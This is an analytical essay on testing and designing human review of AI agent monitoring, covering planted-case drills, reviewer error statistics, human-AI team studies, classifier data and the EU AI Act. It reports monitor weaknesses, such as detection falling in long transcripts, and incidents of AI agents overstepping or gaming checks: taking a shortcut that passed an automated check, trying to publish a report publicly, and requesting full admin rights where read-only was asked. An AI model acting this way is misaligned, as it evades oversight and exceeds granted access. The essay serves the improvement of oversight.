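Airports plant threats to test their screeners, and *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar test for people who use AI. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes an AI system's output worse and checks whether the user rejects it. In the paper's example, an AI drafts doctors' emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a small but important medical error. If a doctor tries to send that draft, the software blocks it. The closest existing practice is companies sending fake scam emails to their own staff.

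For reviewers of AI agents, the most useful drill would probably be a false all-clear. The team takes a harmful transcript and attaches an automated investigation that wrongly concludes that an employee authorised the action. A reviewer who closes the case may have relied too much on the investigation, or may have missed the harm even without it. Hunter and colleagues count the error as overreliance only if the reviewer would have done better alone. The team should therefore give the same transcript to other reviewers without the investigation. If 80% of them escalate it, compared with 50% of those who see the false all-clear, the investigation accounts for the difference.

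Hunter and colleagues warn that drills could make staff anxious or teach them to distrust good advice, and they recommend explaining the purpose afterwards. They would never run a drill in a live nuclear command system. Drills are safer in offline review because the agent has already acted, but a false all-clear on a real incident could still delay the response, so drills should use prepared cases or incidents that the team has already resolved. The proposal includes a design for a trial with about 150 medical students but no results, so there is still no evidence that drills improve reliance.

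### Running a test

The two reviewers in the earlier example have time each week for 80 cases in the main queue and 16 other readings. Their team could run the following test.

1. Collect true flags from past incidents and simulated attacks, false flags on harmless transcripts that took some work to clear, and harmful transcripts that drew no flag. Two people who will not be tested agree on the right answer to each and the evidence for it.
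2. Run every transcript through the real monitor and filter, so that reviewers see genuine scores and summaries. Record any harmful case that these stages drop as a failure of the monitor or filter.
3. Appoint someone outside the team to intercept escalations of planted cases before colleagues start an investigation or change any controls.
4. Tell reviewers that tests will happen, but not when. Add two true flags and two false flags to the queue each week. After 15 weeks there will be 30 of each.
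5. Put an occasional harmful transcript without a flag among the 16 other readings. In some flagged transcripts, include a second harmful step that the monitor did not mark.
6. Score the reason as well as the decision. A reviewer who escalates a transcript over a harmless download has not found the deleted log.
7. Have independent readers audit a random sample of real transcripts that drew no flag.
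8. Give reviewers the answers, and remove the planted cases from the records that the team uses to estimate how often live flags are correct.

If reviewers never open unflagged transcripts, they will miss every harmful one planted there, so the result reflects the review procedure and doesn't measure their skill.

### Realism and reviewers who spot the test

Reviewers may find a planted case easy because it looks artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested 83 screeners on 600 projected images. Screeners more easily detected threats that were poorly aligned with the other objects, such as a bomb at an odd angle to a laptop. Such images made up about a sixth of the total. The researchers estimate that without the misalignment, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

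That is a small distortion, but a planted transcript can be unrealistic in more ways than an X-ray image, such as being too short. Anthropic found that its fuller monitor caught 87% of a hard set of test attacks, but 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless text came before each attack, and 32% when another 200,000 came after it as well. (The last arrangement is less like real use, because the monitor normally runs many times over one transcript.) Length may affect people differently, but a team that tests reviewers on short extracts should not assume that they would do as well on a full session.

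A simple way to check whether planted transcripts stand out is to mix them with real ones and ask someone who has not seen any of them to pick out the planted ones. If that person does clearly better than chance, reviewers may be able to as well. The team should also replace planted cases before they become familiar. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least 10% of its images a year, and detection still rose over time, perhaps partly because screeners had begun to recognise the images.

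Immediate feedback can also falsely reassure reviewers. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the software shows that it contains no projected threat. A reviewer who learns that a suspicious case was not a test might relax in the same way, even though the case is then more urgent. The software should therefore wait until the decision is final before revealing that a case was planted, and it should never confirm that a case is real.

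### The altered base rate

Planting harmful cases makes harm more common, so it can weaken the low-prevalence effect. In the worked example, adding two true flags and two false ones to the 57 filtered flags raises the harmful share only from 13% to 15%, which should make little difference. But planting one harmful case among 16 unflagged transcripts raises the harmful share of those transcripts from about 0.001% to 6%. Reviewers who come to expect a planted case will search harder than they would in ordinary work, so the test will overestimate how well they ordinarily detect harm.

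Half of the flags planted for Ana and Ben were correct, so the share of their escalations that were correct also can't be used to predict that share in the live queue. The team can instead apply each reviewer's error rates to the live mixture. Among the 57 filtered flags, Ana would miss 15% of the 7.2 harmful cases and needlessly escalate 55% of the 49.8 harmless ones, for a loss of about 81C. Ben's loss would be about 40C. Escalating all 57 unread would lose 50C, so Ben's review is better than that policy and Ana's is worse.

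### How many planted cases are enough

If reviewers handle all of n planted cases correctly, a more exact form of the earlier 3/n rule gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 cases this gives 9.5%, so a team whose reviewers escalate all 30 planted true flags cannot rule out that they dismiss nearly one in ten. The table shows how many cases a team needs to rule out lower dismissal rates.

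| To show that the failure rate is below | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Comparing two reviewers takes more cases than most teams can plant. Ana escalated 34 of 40 true flags and Ben escalated 38 of 40, but that difference could easily be due to chance. If their true rates were 85% and 95%, each would have to judge about 140 true flags for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

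These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Thirty versions of one attack are not independent, because a reviewer who understands one will probably understand the others. If the correlation between the results is only 0.1, 30 such cases provide about as much information as eight independent ones, according to the formula for judges who share errors. Planting ten kinds of misbehaviour three times each is better than planting one kind 30 times.

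Small tests of the automated stages have the same weakness. Anthropic's filter surfaced four of five planted transcripts, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 28% to over 99%, so it may surface nearly all the harmful cases it receives or discard most of them. Anthropic also updates the filter regularly without measuring how this affects the harmful cases it lets through, so the result may no longer apply.

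### Auditing silence

Planted cases test only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought of. Reading a random sample of real transcripts can uncover kinds that nobody anticipated, but it gives little information about rare misses, just as it gives little about a low base rate. Even if independent readers check 16 unflagged transcripts every week for a year and find nothing harmful, more than 350 of the 98,991 unflagged transcripts in the worked example could still be harmful.

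An audit of that size would catch a gross failure, such as a monitor that has stopped working on one type of agent. To find rarer misses, a team can read more cases from groups where harm is more likely, including flags the filter dropped, cases that scored just below the threshold and sessions from an agent that has already misbehaved. Dropped flags can include real incidents, as an example from Anthropic shows. Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline, probably because the second stage focused on more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

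Readers should still choose transcripts at random within each group, and the team should calculate a separate rate for each. If readers read 100 of the 952 dropped flags and find one harmful case, the best estimate for that group is about ten, though anything up to about 50 is plausible. Applying the same 1% rate to the unflagged transcripts would give an estimate of nearly a thousand harmful cases without any evidence from that group.

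The auditors should not know which group a transcript came from. They should also draw the sample from the complete logs, because a list of the transcripts the monitor examined leaves out those it skipped. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one of the four incidents in which Claude reached real systems during tests happened in January and came to light only in August. Anthropic's offline monitoring did not cover most test runs, so the monitor may never have examined that incident, in which case an audit limited to transcripts it examined but did not flag would have missed it.

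### What developers publish

GovAI recommended in 2026 that developers publish the share of agents' output they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. It also recommended that synthetic attacks resemble what a real misaligned agent might do.

No developer appears to have published its reviewers' escalation rate. Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, and its test with five transcripts gives a rough figure for one filter. But Anthropic does not say what reviewers did with the four transcripts that came through. According to GovAI, OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. That is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases, and it concerns the monitor, not the reviewers.

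Without the reviewers' rate, nobody outside the company can calculate what share of harmful cases the system catches. If the monitor flags 90% of harmful cases, the filter keeps 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 85% of the ones they receive, then 61% of harmful cases are escalated. Replacing the 80% with the range from Anthropic's five planted transcripts gives a result between 22% and 76%. A developer that publishes these rates should therefore also publish the number of planted cases behind each one.

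## Deciding what the human check is for

A team that knows its reviewers' error rates can also work out whether it would do better without the reviewers. Ana, one of the hypothetical reviewers, judges about half of the 57 filtered flags correctly, while the monitor, which marked all of them unsafe, is correct on only 13%. Yet her review does more harm than escalating all 57 unread, because missing unsafe behaviour is much worse than escalating a flag needlessly.

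Let p be the share of flags that are correct, s the share of false flags the reviewer dismisses, m the share of correct flags the reviewer dismisses, and R the cost of reading one case. Reviewing flags is better than escalating them all unread when:

(1 − p)sC > pmH + R

The left side is the saving from dismissing false flags, and the right side is the loss from misses and reading time. Suppose the loss from reading a case is a tenth of the loss from a needless escalation. A reviewer who dismisses 55% of false flags, as Ben does, can miss at most 6% of the harmful cases. Ben misses 5%, so his review is only just worthwhile. Even a reviewer who dismissed every false flag could miss at most 12%. If a miss were 10 times as bad as a needless escalation, rather than 50 times, Ana's review would be worthwhile too.

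### When people and AI do worse together

Many experiments compare people working with AI to people working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) also compares the combination with whichever of the two did better alone. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23.

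The results depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own by 0.54. One of the studies used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
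|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. The kind of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose among fixed options and gained 0.19 when they created something, though the gain could be due to chance. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no reliable difference. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task, too few to show whether dividing the work is better.

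Newer models have not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature on generative AI and extracted results from 420 papers. In the 171 results that included the AI working alone, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. Combinations did better when the person and the AI divided the work, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

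The results varied too much for these averages to predict how one review team will do. Most of the experiments also measured accuracy or quality, which can be misleading when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, as in Ana's case. A reviewer who reads the same transcript as the monitor, with less time and no other information, is probably in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews. A reviewer who can ask the employee what they authorised has a better chance of improving the decision.

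### Radiologists with and without AI predictions

The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows how people can have useful information of their own and still gain nothing from an AI's. They had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays, some with an AI's probability of disease and some without. Some cases included the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. The researchers scored the radiologists' judgments against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

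The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but on average only the clinical history helped them, reducing their error by 4%.

In the statistical model that best fitted their answers, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its full weight. They also mistakenly treated that evidence as independent of their own reading, and the two errors did not cancel out. When the AI estimated the chance of disease at between 20% and 60%, seeing that figure raised the radiologists' estimates on average, whereas combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. The AI's help improved their judgements when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and worsened them when it was unsure.

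The researchers then calculated who should decide each case, taking into account the radiologist's time and the harm of a missed disease. Their best policy gave most cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. For one lung condition, the policy involved radiologists in only 51% of cases, even when a miss was treated as extremely harmful. It would have assigned many more cases to radiologists working with the AI if they had combined the evidence correctly.

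This supports a monitoring team sending people the cases the monitor is unsure about and letting them judge before they see its verdict. Google DeepMind's fact-checking study also improved accuracy by using human votes only where the AI had low confidence. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their result may not carry over to generative AI. Their radiologists also had to combine the AI's prediction with their own judgement mentally, which a fixed rule can do instead. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different mistakes.

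### What the Claude Code testers would have added

The published totals from Anthropic's experiment show how the testers' decisions on the 1,053 dangerous commands combined with the classifier's:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 |

The classifier alone stopped 937 commands, or 89.0%. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. At that rate, if one command in a thousand were dangerous, people would have to answer about 175,000 prompts for each extra dangerous command they stopped.

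The commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6.

How the two checks are combined matters far more than adding the second check. If users could approve any command the classifier had blocked, and did so as readily as the testers approved commands, only 137 of the 1,053 (13.0%) would be stopped. The true figure should be higher, because real users would probably look harder at a command they knew the classifier had blocked. Even so, letting people overrule a good monitor can do much more harm than letting them only add refusals.

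These numbers are weak evidence about trained reviewers, whose main task is the review itself. The commands were also so clearly dangerous that people could recognise them without knowing anyone's intentions. In real work, deleting a folder may be a disaster or exactly what its owner wanted, and the owner can tell which. The experiment also could not count the benefit of people releasing harmless work that the classifier had wrongly stopped. Time may matter too, since the auditors of sabotaged AI research had 90 minutes for each case and found something that every AI had missed.

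A developer can make the same table for its own reviewers using planted cases. The most useful number in it is how many harmful cases the reviewers catch that the monitor misses.

### Five jobs for a person

"Human review" can refer to several jobs, and a person who adds little in one may be essential in another. The table lists the information that could make a person useful in each job and the mistake to watch for. No experiment has compared these jobs in the review of AI agents, so most of the entries are inferences from the studies of alarms, advice and approval prompts.

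| Job | What the person may know that the monitor does not | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming flags | Whether somebody authorised the action outside the transcript | Dismissing a sound flag after many false ones |
| Overruling blocks | What the user meant, and whether the data matters | Approving a dangerous action to get on with the work |
| Sampling unflagged cases | How people in this field do the task properly | Assuming that an unflagged case must be harmless |
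| Approving plans and irreversible actions | The real goal, and what nobody could restore afterwards | Approving by reflex, or because the monitor raised no objection |
| Investigating causes | What happened in other incidents, and what colleagues remember | Accepting the automated investigation's account |

Having a human confirm flags is worthwhile only if the reviewer can tell correct flags from false ones. If reviewers see only the monitor's summary, the team should consider escalating the filtered flags without human review, or letting reviewers talk to people who know the project.

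**Overruling blocks** is risky because the person whose work has stopped wants it to continue. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier refused and asked the user what to do next. Asking made sense because the user could know whether the report was confidential. But the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which makes accidental approval less likely. For a serious block at an AI developer, someone outside the project should decide whether to overrule it.

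**Sampling unflagged cases** can reveal problems that an automated check was not built to find. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare fruit flies' speeds with a light on and off by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. It used a single fly instead. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the result passed the automated check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps. A monitor that read those steps might have caught it, but the researchers didn't need to be told why every fly had to be counted.

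**Approving plans** lets a person correct an agent before it acts, and Claude Code's users often reject its plans. However, the fruit-fly agent had sound instructions but carried them out badly, so an agent still needs monitoring after its plan is approved. For an irreversible action, the approver should see exactly what will change and whether a backup exists. The approver can also set limits in advance. When an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing records, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the attempt, but an account that could not assign such roles would have prevented it even if nothing had flagged it.

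**Investigating causes** means looking across many cases and changing the system. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from correcting single outputs in real time. An investigator can compare incidents, question colleagues and discover that the same faulty training task caused several flags. The main obstacle is the volume of records. In one system that Passi and Singh discuss, five agents exchanged 90 messages, about 7,200 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Investigators therefore need AI summaries, and should check the central claims against the original logs before changing any controls.

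### Whether to replace routine approval

One reason to replace approval prompts with automated checks is that many users already avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. For many of them, the alternative to a classifier is no check at all. A developer can also improve a classifier by attacking it. After Apollo Research shared a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened auto mode, and its miss rate on the test attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps for individuals and teams.

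In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues against human oversight in general, because people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so follow an AI's advice least when it would help most. Himmelreich concludes that people who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to deferring to the AI. A modest version for flagged cases is to agree beforehand that reviewers will escalate every case unless they find specific evidence, such as written permission. Extending this deference to unflagged cases would be much riskier, because nobody would then look for unsafe behaviour the monitor missed.

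Simon Willison, by contrast, doubts AI-based protections against malicious instructions, because an AI may judge the same input differently each time. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* treats this as a basic objection to the design. The objection is a good argument for fixed limits, such as giving an agent no password for the production database, but a poor one for approval prompts, since people are inconsistent too.

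Passi and Singh argue that agents will always need human oversight, because some failures will remain however good the agents become, and rarer failures are harder to notice. But they don't defend approval prompts. They think a user who cannot properly see or control what an agent is doing mainly serves as someone to blame. They want developers to add a few deliberate stopping points, and organisations to give overseers the time, authority and expertise to use them.

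Both sides agree that people do routine approval badly, but they disagree about how much human judgement to keep elsewhere. Anthropic is more cautious on this than its headline result might suggest. It still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when Claude makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

The company's experiment provides no evidence that people do this well. The advice is still reasonable, because such changes are few, the user may know the system, and a failure can be very expensive. Suppose one in 500 production changes that the classifier allows would cause a serious failure, and a careful reviewer would catch half of those. Review is then worthwhile if a failure costs more than 1,000 times as much as a review. At ten minutes a review, that is about 170 hours of work, and a long outage could easily cost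 more than that. If the reviewer approved by reflex and caught only 5%, a failure would have to cost more than 10,000 times as much as a review.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers "remain aware" of possible automation bias. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

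Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first, listed in the Act's Annex III, includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The second is AI in products that Annex I covers. A developer's review of its own coding agents probably falls outside both groups, but an agent that screens job applicants could fall within the first.

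These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

Article 14's demand that overseers be aware of automation bias is modest, and awareness alone did little to protect Skitka's students from their aid's mistakes. The article also mentions only the risk of relying on a system too much, although an overseer who dismisses correct warnings can do as much harm. A provider might satisfy the wording on automation bias with a page of training material. Testing its overseers on planted cases, including both wrong outputs and correct warnings, would provide much better evidence that they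 can do the job.
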